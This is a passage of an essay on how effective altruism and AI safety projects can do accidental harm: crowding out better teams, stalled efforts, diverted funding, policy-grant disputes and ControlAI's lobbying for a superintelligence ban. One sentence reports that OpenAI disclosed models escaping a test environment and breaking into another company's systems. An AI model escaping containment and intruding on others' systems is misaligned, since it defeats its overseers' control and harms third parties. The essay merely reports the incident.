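People who believe that the best projects do a hundred times as much good as the average one can't dismiss a ratio of four as far-fetched. But the chance of displacing a team probably falls as the team gets better. A team four times as good can usually see that the existing project is weak, and it will more easily persuade a funder to back a second attempt. The team most likely to be displaced is a strong one that is too modest or polite to compete.

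The formula also assumes that the displaced people do nothing else, whereas most of them will find other work. 80,000 Hours raised this complication about the medical student, whose first aid left the ambulance free for another patient. If the displaced team does *c* units of good a year elsewhere, the yearly loss is only *b* − *c*. Suppose the training programme has a 50 per cent chance of displacing a rival team that would have done 50 units of good a year. The programme does 100 units of net harm if the displaced team gives up altogether, but 40 units of net good if that team does 35 units of good a year elsewhere.

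A project that achieves nothing is harmful on balance if it has any chance of crowding out an effective team, because it has no benefits of its own to offset that risk.

### Projects that stalled

80,000 Hours considers this one of the most avoidable and damaging forms of crowding out. It has heard several people say they didn't want to start a local effective altruism group because one already existed, but the existing group then became neglected or entirely inactive. These are second-hand reports about a small number of groups, but the people gave their own reasons for not starting one, and most claims of displacement lack that kind of evidence.

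The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has reported similar failures on a larger scale. At the beginning of 2019 it had 20 staff and ten projects that took significant staff time, including conferences, an online forum, two grant programmes and support for local groups. In *Mistakes we've made*, CEA concedes that it was "staking a claim" on projects that others might have done better, for example by funding good projects that CEA was slow to fund.

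CEA's programme of small grants, EA Grants, was a nearly pure example of a project deterring others. Several times during 2018, CEA said it would open a round of applications at a particular time and then did not. It believes this misled people about whether the movement needed other sources of funding. In 2017 it also publicly promised an online platform for local groups, then cancelled it the next year without promptly telling people. In July 2020 it said it expected to reopen grants for community organisers around January 2021, but it postponed this and said nothing about the timing until March.

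These admissions are good evidence that an organisation can occupy a field without doing much in it. They are weaker evidence of harm, because CEA doesn't name any team that held back because of it. CEA is also describing its own record, and one critic who reviewed its history thought CEA understated how many mistakes it had made and how long they lasted.

In January 2021, CEA tried to undo this deterrence by publishing a list of ten kinds of work it was not focusing on, so that others would know how neglected they were (CEA 2021). The list included career advice, reaching rich donors, and community building for particular causes such as AI safety. CEA added that it had sometimes acted as if it alone determined the movement's future, which it thought was often a mistake, and that more than one group could usefully work in the same area. But it also warned that projects in these areas could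 damage the movement's reputation or make it harder for later projects to succeed, and it referred readers to the lists of accidental harms. A cautious reader could have been unsure whether CEA wanted them to start such a project.

The list doesn't seem to have solved the problem. In July 2026, the EA Forum post *Maybe do the thing you wish CEA would do* still told people that they did not need to wait for CEA to give them a role. It advised them to write down their idea, get comments and start with the smallest workable version. One reader replied that too many people treated CEA as an authority on everything in effective altruism, when it was a group of staff whom the community paid to do "the safe, repeatable stuff".

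A prominent AI safety project has also stalled. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team broke up in May 2024 after both of its leaders left, and one of them, Jan Leike, said that it had been struggling to get enough computing power. An outsider who believed the original promise could reasonably have concluded that a rich company was handling the problem. However, OpenAI used the project to offer $10 million in grants for research elsewhere, which would have drawn people into the subject. Researchers who joined the team also gave up other work, though several later continued the same research at other companies.

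The history of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute suggests that able people often find ways to continue their work when their organisation stalls. Its university faculty froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020, which left it unable to grow, and it closed in April 2024. Its AI governance researchers had already set up the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2021 as a separate organisation, free of the university's restrictions.

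### Star scientists and the people they keep out

The best measurements of deterrence come from medical science. Pierre Azoulay, who had earlier led the study of retractions, worked with Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin on a 2019 study of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They compared these scientists' small fields with similar fields whose stars were still alive. The timing of a premature death has little to do with the state of a field, so differences that appear afterwards are probably due to the star's absence.

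After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published much less in the field. Scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8 per cent more. Many were new to the field, and their papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Within about five years, their additional papers had made up for the drop in the collaborators' output.

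When they died, few of the stars had enough control over journals or grants to keep anyone out. Outsiders had apparently stayed away by choice, because they didn't want to challenge the leading figure. They were also slower to enter the field when the star's surviving colleagues were a close-knit group or controlled important resources, so a person can continue to keep others out of a field even after leaving it.

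This is strong evidence that deterrence happens and keeps out some good researchers, but it doesn't show that the fields would have been better off without their stars. The newcomers roughly replaced the lost papers, and the star's own contribution had stopped as well. An 8 per cent increase is also modest for an event as drastic as the death of a field's leader.

80,000 Hours addresses its warning to people who are thinking of starting something and may not be capable of it, but the scientists who deterred outsiders in the study were the best in their fields. CEA was likewise well known when it discouraged others. 80,000 Hours was new when it delayed other career research, but the movement was then so small that even a new project could stand out. In a larger field, a newcomer is probably too obscure to deter many people, so the advice to consider whom one might keep out seems more useful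 there to established organisations than to beginners.

Paul Christiano took the possibility seriously in his own case. When he listed ways in which his alignment research might turn out to have been bad for the world, he ordered them roughly by plausibility and put crowding out at the top. The people he displaced might have done better because they were more able or just because there were more of them. He described several ways this could happen:

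- Researchers might feel that they had to engage with his writing to be taken seriously, and find that annoying.
- His influence might make the field look like a confused mess with sloppy standards.
- People might feel that alignment was under control and work on something else.
- He might claim ideas that others would have developed further, which would leave them less credit and less reason to enter the field.

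The worry that alignment would seem under control is a case of deterrence. The others are closer to occupation, because newcomers can see that there is work to do but don't like the terms on which they could enter the field. Further down the list, he considered that he might convince people to worry less about alignment, which would reduce investment in it.

Christiano ranked crowding out first among the possible harms, but he was answering a question that assumed his work had done harm, so the ranking doesn't show that he thought it likely. Alignment research has since spread well beyond his approach, into interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities and many other areas, which suggests that he did not close the field to other ideas. He could still have put off a few unusually good people. In the medical study too, the fields were active while their stars were alive, and the missing papers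 became apparent only by comparison.

### Whether new projects take money from old ones

Diverting money does less harm when the total supply can grow, and research on ordinary donors suggests that it can. Kimberley Scharf, Sarah Smith and Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm found that major disaster appeals increased British donors' total giving without taking money from other charities, although donors changed the timing of some of their other gifts.

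Tatyana Deryugina and Benjamin Marx reached a similar conclusion about American donors by studying giving after deadly tornadoes. Households living well outside a tornado's path gave more after it struck, and charities in their own areas did not lose money. The estimates rule out other charities losing more than about 16 cents for each extra dollar given.

Grants can displace donations. James Andreoni and Abigail Payne studied more than 8,000 American charities that received government grants, and found that each extra dollar of grant money reduced private donations to the same charity by about 75 cents. Nearly all of the drop came from charities cutting back on fundraising, and hardly any from donors deciding that the charities no longer needed their money.

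These results are compatible if many people give mainly when asked. An appeal then brings in money that would not otherwise have gone to charity, and a charity that stops asking loses donations that may not go to other charities. Andreoni and Payne measured giving to the charity that got the grant, so they can't show whether its former donors gave to another cause or kept the money. If the donors gave elsewhere, the grant indirectly helped other charities.

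AI safety has depended much more on a few foundations than on the general public, so disaster appeals are a poor comparison. A foundation doesn't usually find extra money because a request is moving. If it has set aside a fixed sum for AI safety this year, a grant to one organisation does leave less for the others. If it would otherwise have saved the money, the grant leaves less for work several years from now, which could be more or less valuable depending on how soon dangerous systems arrive.

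The risk of diversion therefore depends on where a project gets its money. A group takes little from existing organisations if its donors weren't already interested in AI safety, even if the group isn't very good, but one that applies to the same three foundations as everybody else needs to be better than the best applicant it displaces. Vollmer said in the 2018 talk that some projects create new resources for the movement by bringing in people who go on to do other things or helping existing members gain skills.

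Asya Bergal thought the LTFF should fund mostly high-quality work even if it had unlimited money, because the quality of existing work affects who joins the movement. She did not think this made much difference to its decisions with the money it actually had. She saw a shortage of mentors and competent people, which suggests that by then a project was more likely to do harm by taking up the time of experienced staff than by taking money.

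### The time spent on Intentional Insights

Intentional Insights, which promoted rational thinking and effective giving to a general audience, is the lists' main real example of a project that wasted senior people's time, and it is unusually well documented. In August 2016 Jeff Kaufman, a donor and volunteer in the movement, posted about a single exchange with the group's founder, and the discussion grew to more than 500 comments. As he explained in *Details Behind the InIn Document* (2016), readers raised many more complaints, and he began collecting the evidence in a document with others' help. The document was nearly complete by the end of August but didn't appear until 24 October, after about 2,000 edits and two rounds of comments from the founder.

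*Concerns with Intentional Insights* (Kaufman, Lewis and colleagues, 2016) reported that Intentional Insights had claimed collaborations with organisations that had not agreed to them, that its paid contractors had praised its work online without disclosing the connection, and that it had overstated how many people it reached. The paper also rejected several other accusations as mistaken and credited the group with placing articles in prominent outlets.

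Three years later, commenters on Kulveit's *How x-risk projects are different from startups* (2019) disagreed about how much harm Intentional Insights had done. Halffull said the community had recognised the problem and handled it well, so the organisation did almost no damage. Vollmer answered that the damage was the opportunity cost. He guessed that the document alone had taken senior staff several weeks, and that several organisations had also discussed the matter internally. He thought the case showed how much harm one person could do.

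Kaufman's account gives some support to both. The five named contributors included employees of CEA, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Humanity Institute, so experienced people did spend time on the document. But Kaufman says everybody worked on it in their spare time, and that it took so long to finish partly because effective altruists can be perfectionists. Some of those hours probably came out of evenings and weekends instead of important projects.

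Even a generous estimate of the time lost is fairly small. If the document took six weeks of full-time work and the internal discussions took another 12, the total would be 18 weeks, or about a third of one person's working year. This would have been a nuisance for the organisations involved, but far from enough to set back a field. Halffull and Vollmer were also partly talking about different things, since Halffull seems to have meant visible damage and Vollmer was counting lost work.

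The critics could have spent less time on their inquiry. One reader complained that the document was far too charitable, applied the standards of a court of law and wasted people's time, when the community needed a way to say that it had had enough. Another thought that such a thorough and fair inquiry would be valuable in the long run because it set a good precedent. The inquiry also had quick results. Within a week, the movement's Facebook group had banned the organization, CEA had disavowed it, and it appeared to have lost donors.

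The larger waste may have been inside Intentional Insights. According to one contributor to the document, the founder had said that staff, assistants and volunteers together worked about 1,000 hours a week, so each week they would have spent more than the 720 hours estimated above. One of the group's best-placed articles, on *Time* magazine's website, had sent only 132 clicks to the charities and evaluators it recommended. Kaufman and colleagues had found the founder's other figures unreliable, so the 1,000 hours may be wrong too, and most of the volunteers might never have worked on effective altruism otherwise. But if even a tenth of them would have, their time would soon have exceeded the senior staff's.

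The group may also have diverted donations. Carl Shulman, another contributor, understood that some donors to the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation his wife ran, had been more receptive to the group's fundraising because of its apparent ties to the Center. He gave no amounts. This matches 80,000 Hours' warning about projects that exaggerate their impact.

### Replacing a weak team

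Bergal included the risk of a worse team crowding out a better one on the LTFF's list, but considered it fairly rare. She thought it applied mostly to people who wanted to work with policymakers or on certain kinds of outreach within the movement. She also thought a shortage of projects with a real chance of success limited the field much more than the danger that one project would be worse than its successor.

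Her exceptions make sense, because in these areas one group often speaks for everyone. A legislator who has agreed to hear from one AI safety organisation may not want to meet nine more, whereas ten research teams can study the same question without interfering with each other, and readers can ignore the bad ones. The worry therefore matters most to funders deciding whether to fund a policy team.

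Someone who replied to Bergal thought the concern was a sign that something was wrong with the movement. Big companies often put together an imperfect team because the work is urgent. If it does badly, they move its members to other projects and find better people. Effective altruists, by contrast, seemed to expect nonprofits never to close, so they had to be very sure before setting one up. The commenter proposed having larger organisations that could start new initiatives internally and let the successful ones become independent after a few years.

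The formula supports this reply. In the example of the training programme with a 50 per cent chance of displacing a rival, the rival has to be two and a half times as good if the programme lasts ten years, but six times as good if it closes after three. This assumes that the rival is still willing to start when the role becomes free, and that somebody will close the programme, which is harder in a charity whose staff depend on it for their income. Bergal suggested a safety net for people who generally do good work, so that they could wind down a project without fearing for their livelihood, but she recognised that this could create some bad incentives. Larger organisations have drawbacks as well. CEA, the closest thing the movement had to a big organisation with many internal projects, was slow to end the ones that weren't working.

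80,000 Hours also warns against the opposite mistake of leaving a gap for somebody else who never comes. Suppose five people could each fill a role, but each has only a 20 per cent chance of starting because they worry about crowding out the others. If they decide independently, there is about a 33 per cent chance that nobody starts. If each has a 50 per cent chance of starting, the chance that nobody does falls to 3 per cent, but the chance that at least two do rises from 26 to 81 per cent.

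Whether duplication is worse than a gap depends on the work. Two AI safety newsletters do each other little harm, and readers can choose between them, but two groups claiming to represent AI safety in the same capital city could confuse the people they are trying to persuade. In either case, the five people would do better to talk to each other than to guess. 80,000 Hours recommends asking around before starting to see if anyone has similar plans, and then whether to merge, collaborate or agree on who should go ahead. This takes a few conversations, but it can't identify people who would have thought of the idea a year later.

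## How the warnings were applied to AI policy and advocacy

80,000 Hours gives four reasons why AI policy and strategy may be the riskiest work it recommends. People dispute whether the problem is legitimate, the field has no settled reputation, success is hard to measure, and a key goal is to coordinate groups with conflicting interests. The fourth reason distinguishes policy from most technical research. Opponents of a weak bill will quote it, which is less likely to happen to a weak paper on interpretability.

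80,000 Hours recommended work in AI policy despite the warnings. In 2017 it published a guide to careers in AI policy and strategy by the researcher Miles Brundage. In early 2019, a few months after the article on accidental harm, Niel Bowerman argued on its website for building expertise in American AI policy through graduate study, think tanks and government jobs. This emphasis on learning first matches the general advice to train for one to three years.

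The delay did little harm at the time. Somebody who began in early 2019 would have finished three years of training months before ChatGPT made governments want advice on AI. But somebody who began in 2022 would still have been training during the AI safety summit of 2023. The advice covers how long to prepare, but not how to weigh preparation against how fast events are moving.

### Hilton's guidance on policy risk

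In 2019 Sam Hilton, who worked with a British parliamentary group on future generations, complained that people in effective altruism were making opposite mistakes. He had met researchers who were afraid to make policy suggestions and funders who avoided anything to do with policy. He had also met people with no experience who were planning campaigns that could do harm.

Hilton argued that officials ignore almost everybody, so someone without money, contacts, political support or a platform is unlikely to change a policy by accident. He estimated that about a dozen groups in Britain were already asking for more long-term policymaking, and that perhaps another dozen wanted action on AI. A researcher who ends a paper with a bad recommendation therefore does little damage, but a campaigner whom politicians already want to meet should think about the dangers in detail.

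Hilton also objected when people asked him for "low risk" policies, because he thought the risk depended mostly on who proposed a policy, to whom and how. A firm demand is riskier than one item in a list of possibilities, and an idea is more likely to become partisan if somebody raises it at election time. A big change can also be safer to propose than a small one. Lengthening the time between elections would alter the whole political system, but Hilton considered it a low-risk request if there was good evidence for it. One reader, who designed policies for a living, replied that campaigners often asked for things costing a few thousand pounds, whereas the reader seldom got to work on anything under £10 million.

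A warning that depends on whether anyone is listening is more useful than a warning about a whole field, because it gives most people less reason to worry and a few people more. Its weakness is that a recommendation that nobody listens to can't do much good either. Attention can also come late, since a paper ignored in 2019 was still online when officials looked for ideas about AI in 2023.

Hilton warned campaigners against always following either the most or the least cautious member of a group. He urged funders to accept some risk and to consult people across the movement who had worked in policy. Three years later he suspected that funders were being too cautious.

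### The dispute over the Long-Term Future Fund

Hilton (2022), in *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, reported that the LTFF invited applications for policy work but seemed to rarely fund it. In the fund's public reports, he found one grant for influencing policy, a 2019 grant to him for an existing project. The fund told him of at least one more that it had not written up.

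He knew of five rejected applicants without having looked for them. One worked at an established think tank, three were groups that wanted to start something like a think tank, and one was a group planning a mass campaign. All five seemed competent to him, and one later got money from FTX.

Applicants reported odd reasons for the rejections. Some had heard that the fund saw large downside risks but could not explain what they were. Others had heard that it wanted to support them but that an anonymous person had vetoed the grant, or that it worried they might succeed and then be hard to shut down. Applicants who hear only of "downside risks" don't know what to fix, whereas they could respond to a specific concern, for example by sending somebody else to meetings if their director irritates officials.

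Hilton called his evidence circumstantial and accepted that the rejected projects might all have been harmful. His sample was also skewed, because he had met these applicants by chance and successful ones often kept quiet. One of the fund's managers said nearly all policy applicants asked the fund not to publish anything about them, so it often referred them to private donors.

Oliver Habryka, a manager at the fund who also ran the online forum LessWrong, replied first. Hilton had described an hour-long interview about whether all policy work was a waste of time. Habryka recognised it as his own conversation with Hilton and thought the description unfair. He said he had wanted to know how Hilton would overcome obstacles that many people in policy had described to him, and that he often asked alignment researchers equally blunt questions.

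Habryka was probably the fund's biggest sceptic about policy. He had seen several attempts to get clever people into government fail, and he thought seeking power this way was somewhat uncooperative. He also believed that another piece of bad policy advocacy did more harm than another piece of bad alignment research, though he gave no example of either. Hilton replied that none of the five applicants had proposed placing people in government.

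Asya Bergal, who led the fund, confirmed the main complaint. She had a much higher bar for projects that dealt with policymakers than for policy research, which the fund supported regularly. In the previous year, the fund had made three grants for work with policymakers, two of them to new projects. She was also stricter with organisations than with other projects, because an organisation may carry on after its funder has lost faith in it.

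For borderline cases, Bergal relied heavily on people who worked in policy. She considered them stakeholders because other people's badly run projects could damage their work. But she found that they disagreed surprisingly often about which projects were good, so it mattered a lot whom she asked.

That disagreement makes the anonymous objections harder to defend. Not knowing which expert the fund asked matters little if most would have said the same thing, but if they would have disagreed, the applicant can't point out, for example, that the adviser runs a competing project or knows only another country's politics. Secrecy does encourage frank advice, and as a compromise, a reader suggested that the fund ask its advisers whether they minded being named.

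Hilton feared that a nervous fund manager might consult many outside experts and drop a project if any one of them objected. Someone from the fund replied that it rarely asked more than one or two, but that a negative view from an expert on policy or biological risk was usually enough for it to reject a project. Consulting one or two advisers will block far fewer good projects than giving ten advisers a veto each, but it leaves no one to correct their mistakes.

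### Bergal's four dangers

Bergal listed four ways that projects dealing with policymakers can do harm, and a commenter who knew several effective altruist funders responded to each.

The first was that a project might push a harmful policy. The commenter replied that lobbyists, think tanks, agencies and journalists all try to influence any policy that matters, so a proposal needs broad support to succeed, and bad ideas tend to fail or get weakened. This fairly describes how hard it is to pass a law, but the process removes proposals that powerful groups dislike, which are not necessarily the harmful ones. A bad rule that suited the largest AI companies might pass quite easily.

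The commenter pointed to a recent test of the danger of making an issue partisan. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, a researcher with ties to effective altruism, ran for Congress in Oregon as a Democrat, with support from two of the party's largest donors. Longtermism did not become a partisan issue as a result. However, Flynn lost the primary, so Republicans never had a reason to campaign against him, and the commenter admitted that the question was still unsettled.

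Bergal's third danger was that officials might come to see people who care about the long-term future as off-putting, unrealistic or incompetent. The commenter thought an off-putting advocate would make no progress and so do little harm beyond wasting the grant. Bergal disagreed, because people who want to meet policymakers often manage to, and the policymakers form an impression whether or not the proposal advances. She seems to be right. The commenter was also reassured that longtermism had rich and respected allies, of whom Sam Bankman-Fried was then the most prominent.

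The last danger was "taking up the space", which would force later groups to work through the existing one. The commenter said that a government has too many points of access for one organisation to occupy them all. Bergal answered that when other advocates hold back, it is usually because they assume somebody has the subject covered or feel awkward about competing. She said she had seen this happen to other projects in effective altruism.

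Bergal agreed that most grants were very unlikely to lead to harmful policies or partisan division, and that these harms would mostly come from projects that were unusually good at getting things done. She also said that the rejected projects she remembered hadn't seemed to have much upside, mainly because what they wanted policymakers to do wasn't very good. On this account, the risks mattered only because the potential benefits were so small.

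Suppose a project has a 10 per cent chance of getting its policy adopted and a 5 per cent chance of leaving a bad impression that does 10 units of harm. If the policy is worth 4 units, the project does 0.1 units of harm on average, and a funder should turn it down. If the policy is worth 40, the project does 3.5 units of good on average. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore still disagree about the grant because they value the policy differently.

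The commenter also complained that funders rarely considered the risk of doing nothing, such as who would influence the policymaker instead. Hilton had similarly argued that a grant can pay for a communications specialist who makes the project safer, and that refusing a grant can mean missing a rare opportunity such as the one COVID-19 created. He also feared that a higher bar for action than for research would produce a movement that only studied problems.

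### Judging the rejections

The dispute is good evidence that the warnings affected decisions, because the person in charge of the fund said they did and listed the dangers she had in mind, though it is poor evidence about AI policy in particular. Hilton later said that none of the applications he knew about focused on AI, whereas Bergal said that many of the projects the fund had rejected did, so they were partly arguing about different applicants.

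Bergal and Hilton also disagreed less about AI than their exchange suggests. Bergal thought the field lacked good, concrete requests to make of policymakers. Hilton thought there were plenty, such as caution about military uses of AI, but he agreed that British AI policy had very little chance of reducing the risk of extinction. He guessed that AI was about three times as dangerous as engineered diseases and unknown threats, but that British policy could address those threats about six times as easily. By those guesses, an hour of policy work would do about twice as much good if spent on those threats instead of AI.

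A little over a year later, the British government hosted the AI safety summit and set up an institute to test advanced models. Hilton and Bergal had both underestimated how soon officials would want proposals. Neither could have known that ChatGPT was coming, but a funder who expects such surprises has a reason to support a few competent groups before officials are interested.

The dispute doesn't show whether the fund was right to reject the projects. If a rejected project never starts, nobody can observe the good or harm it would have done. The accepted projects provide little evidence either, partly because so many were secret. The best available check would be to follow the applicants who found money elsewhere, as one of Hilton's five did, and compare their projects with similar ones that the fund narrowly approved. With so few grants, even that comparison would show only whether something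 had gone badly wrong.

Some readers blamed the fund's caution on its staff, because all four managers then listed on its website had computer science degrees and none had worked in policy. The page was out of date, and the fund had already taken on Rebecca Kagan, who had experience of federal agencies, think tanks and campaigns. A staff member also doubted that specialists would be more generous, having found that a background in forecasting did not make them keener on forecasting grants.

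### Speaking openly about the danger

While funders argued about small projects, others began to question whether advocates should hide their worst fears. In December 2022 Katja Grace, who led the research group AI Impacts, published an essay urging people worried about AI to seriously consider slowing its development. Many had dismissed the idea as impossible or as hostile to AI researchers. Grace replied that societies had held back other technologies, including human cloning, and that a country gains nothing by winning a race to build something that kills its own people. She also thought persuading people of the danger did not look especially hard.

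Grace was asking people to examine the option of slowing AI, and did not claim that every campaign for it would help. Her essay exposes a weakness in the advice to reject any plan with a large possible downside. A clumsy attempt to slow AI could provoke a backlash or favour a less careful country, but letting AI continue at full speed could also do great harm.

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told people to say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often", even if they work in AI policy. He argued that listeners copy the speaker's attitude. They treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if an advocate seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the advocate presents it as an obvious and serious threat. Caution could therefore create the bad impression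 it was meant to prevent. He also suspected that many people mistook their own discomfort for evidence that the audience would react badly.

Part of his evidence was the reception of the book on extinction that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky were about to publish. It won endorsements from people far outside the field, including Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. But anyone put off by the argument would have declined to endorse the book, so the endorsements show that some eminent people could hear the message calmly but not how many could not.

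One reader of the essay wrote that prevailing messages of caution were a significant reason they had stayed quiet, which they now regretted. This is direct evidence that such warnings had an effect, though it comes from only one person.

### ControlAI's count of lawmakers

Gabriel Alfour, who devised the strategy of ControlAI, strongly criticised the warnings. ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns to prevent superintelligence. It emails lawmakers it has never met, briefs those who agree to meet, and asks them to take a public position. In *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community*, Alfour (2026) wrote that many experts had advised against this approach. They had said that politicians would not be receptive to talk of extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation, and some had mentioned downside risks and recommended raising current issues instead.

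He concluded that "they were wrong." In just over a year, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had supported its campaign. The House of Lords had held two debates on the subject in January 2026.

ControlAI (2026) reports that about half of the lawmakers who heard the briefing were persuaded. A reader might infer three-quarters from the totals, but these include supporters who signed without a meeting. By March 2026 the organisation had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 American congressional offices.

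The most detailed assessment is by lgonza and a co-author, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. They counted 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, of whom 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff had done the briefings. The authors compared the campaign with eight others, including these three:

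| Campaign | Lawmakers | Time taken | Lawmakers a year | What they signed or backed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | A statement on superintelligence |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 87 | A call for a referendum on EU membership |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | A parliamentary motion on climate law |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | A climate and nature bill |

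ControlAI did well for a small organisation that started without contacts. Its pace is more impressive because all eight comparisons were well-known and fairly successful campaigns. But lgonza and the co-author disclosed that they belong to a group some ControlAI staff founded, and that ControlAI commented on their draft. They also acknowledged that signatures are not policy, and that some lawmakers might have reached the same view without a briefing.

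The statement asked for less than Alfour's description may suggest. It noted that Nobel laureates and company executives had called the risk of extinction a global priority, said that superintelligence would compromise national security, and asked the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. A Labour MP could therefore sign it as a request that the party do what it had promised.

A critic who replied to Alfour counted 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112 supporters. For comparison, 33 MPs had signed a recent motion about the dangers of chatbots. The critic also looked up five supporters at random and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. Others, including the director of a French organisation that does similar work, were more impressed.

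### What support can't rule out

If the experts warned that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction, the more than one hundred signatures Alfour reported show that they were wrong, at least about backbenchers and peers in Britain. But he didn't name or quote the experts, so nobody else can check what they predicted.

The figures don't refute the claim that open advocacy does damage, because they don't show how the meetings affected lawmakers who declined to sign. Suppose ControlAI briefs 160 lawmakers and 80 of them sign. The other 80 may simply be uninterested, or the meeting may have left them unwilling to discuss AI with anyone again. Warnings about poisoning the well concern the second possibility, but neither ControlAI nor its assessors report what those who declined thought of the meeting.

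Ministers, the people who matter most, are also largely missing from ControlAI's meetings. lgonza and the co-author found at least 530 documented meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its allies over roughly the same period, compared with about one for ControlAI. A minister put off by a campaign might never agree to meet it, and nobody would record that as a loss.

There is some evidence that the campaign did not alienate many lawmakers. It kept gaining supporters, which would have been difficult if the early briefings had discredited ControlAI in Parliament. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, says that each new supporter makes the next meeting slightly easier to get. ControlAI could test this by publishing monthly counts of the lawmakers it approached, those who agreed to meet and those who signed.

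The advice to stick to current issues can itself do harm. ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings made with AI, before it began campaigning about extinction. Habryka called the deepfake campaign misleading and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it had misled anyone. Whoever is right, advocates who campaign on one danger while worrying mainly about another invite this suspicion, which they could avoid by talking openly about extinction.

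Raising the alarm about AI openly may cause a different kind of harm. After the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, Transformer published an argument that such violence may have been foreseeable, because a technical community had raised the alarm before building a broad movement that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. A single attack isn't enough to establish this, but if it is true, the remedy would be a larger and better organised campaign, which is the opposite of what the lists of accidental harms tend to encourage.

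### From a statement to a ban

ControlAI's supporters went much further in September 2026, when the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development and use of superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. The government said a ban was not the right approach.

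More than 70 is close to the 93 Westminster supporters ControlAI had in May, so many lawmakers were evidently willing to go well beyond the original statement. This answers some of the doubts about how much the signatures meant. But ControlAI can't take all the credit, because in July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems, and lawmakers who had never met a campaigner could read about it in the news.

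The American version is a better test of Bergal's fear that an issue will become partisan. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced one in the House the next day. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that both would create a federal department of AI. The House bill would also halt work on advanced systems until the department had staff and safety rules, and people who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

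The headline of Wu (2026), *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, shows how the proposal could become associated with one party. Sanders wanted candidates to start talking about it immediately, less than two months before the midterm elections. According to Hilton's earlier guidance, ideas are more likely to be politicised at election time. In Britain, by contrast, ControlAI's supporters came from several parties.

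ControlAI also advised on the American bill, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish news report that describes both countries' bills as unlikely to pass. It also mentions the AI Kill Switch Act, a milder bill that Republicans and Democrats sponsored together in July, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. If Republicans abandon that bill and explain that AI safety has become a progressive cause, that will be some direct evidence for Bergal's worry. If they continue to support it, the ban will have done less damage than she might have expected. American voters had not divided along party lines on AI rules as of 2025, so there was still bipartisan support to lose.

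### When nobody knows whether the work helps

Arguments for caution continued as advocacy grew. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, made an unusually strong one in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He thought a person's work on AI safety had worse than 51-to-49 odds of turning out to be good rather than bad. He still called AI safety a great cause and said he was excited to work on it.

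*Quotes*, a collection of remarks about how AI safety work can backfire, includes several of Karnofsky's reasons. An alignment technique might displace a better one or give people a false sense of security. Policy work almost always centralises or decentralises power, and either could be disastrous. A safety researcher might annoy the wrong person at the wrong time, and Karnofsky had heard many stories of this happening. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, added that a group of humans might use alignment techniques to seize power.

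Most of these differ from the side effects that Paul Christiano thought people exaggerated. He was comparing a large intended benefit with a small accidental harm, while Karnofsky was mostly describing cases where the intended effect may itself be bad, because reducing one danger increases another. In the same collection, former OpenAI director Helen Toner gave the example that a handful of AI companies would be easier to regulate than a large number, but would leave very few people in control of an extremely powerful technology.

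Whether such a trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely people think each disaster is. In his conversation with Toner, Wiblin said that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere from one in a thousand to one in two. Suppose a policy would cut that chance by a tenth but add one percentage point to the chance of an equally bad seizure of power by humans. Someone who starts at one in two would expect the policy to reduce the total danger by four points, while someone who starts at one in a thousand would expect it to increase the danger by almost one point. The two effects cancel out at a starting estimate of one in ten.

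Work with close to even odds of doing good or harm can still be worthwhile if the stakes are large enough. If the good and bad results are equally large, a 51 per cent chance of success is worth a fiftieth of the good result, which may be a lot when the stakes are enormous. But it is hard to know that the chance is 51 per cent and not 49. The compiler of the collection doubts that anyone can weigh these effects precisely enough to say whether an intervention is good or bad on average without making an arbitrary choice.

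The effects of staying out of AI policy are just as hard to foresee, so this uncertainty is not a reason to do nothing. It also doesn't support the usual compromise of keeping options open. Karnofsky pointed out that giving a government the power to act later is not neutral, because nobody knows who will be in office or what they will want.

In June 2026 Elias Schmied published a list of the dangers he took seriously, saying that he knew of no good list for AI safety as a whole. He included bad regulation, conflict between great powers, activism that turns people against the cause, and research that companies use to look safe. He also repeated the charge that safety advocates had helped found the leading AI companies. Some of his entries are not on any of the 2018 lists. For example, he warned that attempts to control AI systems might make them hostile, or might wrong them if their welfare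 matters morally, and that rule by the wrong humans could be worse than rule by AI.

Schmied left out two possibilities that a reader thought he should have included. One was that the future might contain more suffering than happiness, so that saving humanity would do harm. Schmied said he had explained this omission in a footnote. The other was that AI might prove safe and useful, in which case safety work would have had downsides and little benefit. The reader accepted that this mattered less to someone concerned mainly with the very long term, and Schmied agreed that he should have stated this long-term focus as an assumption.

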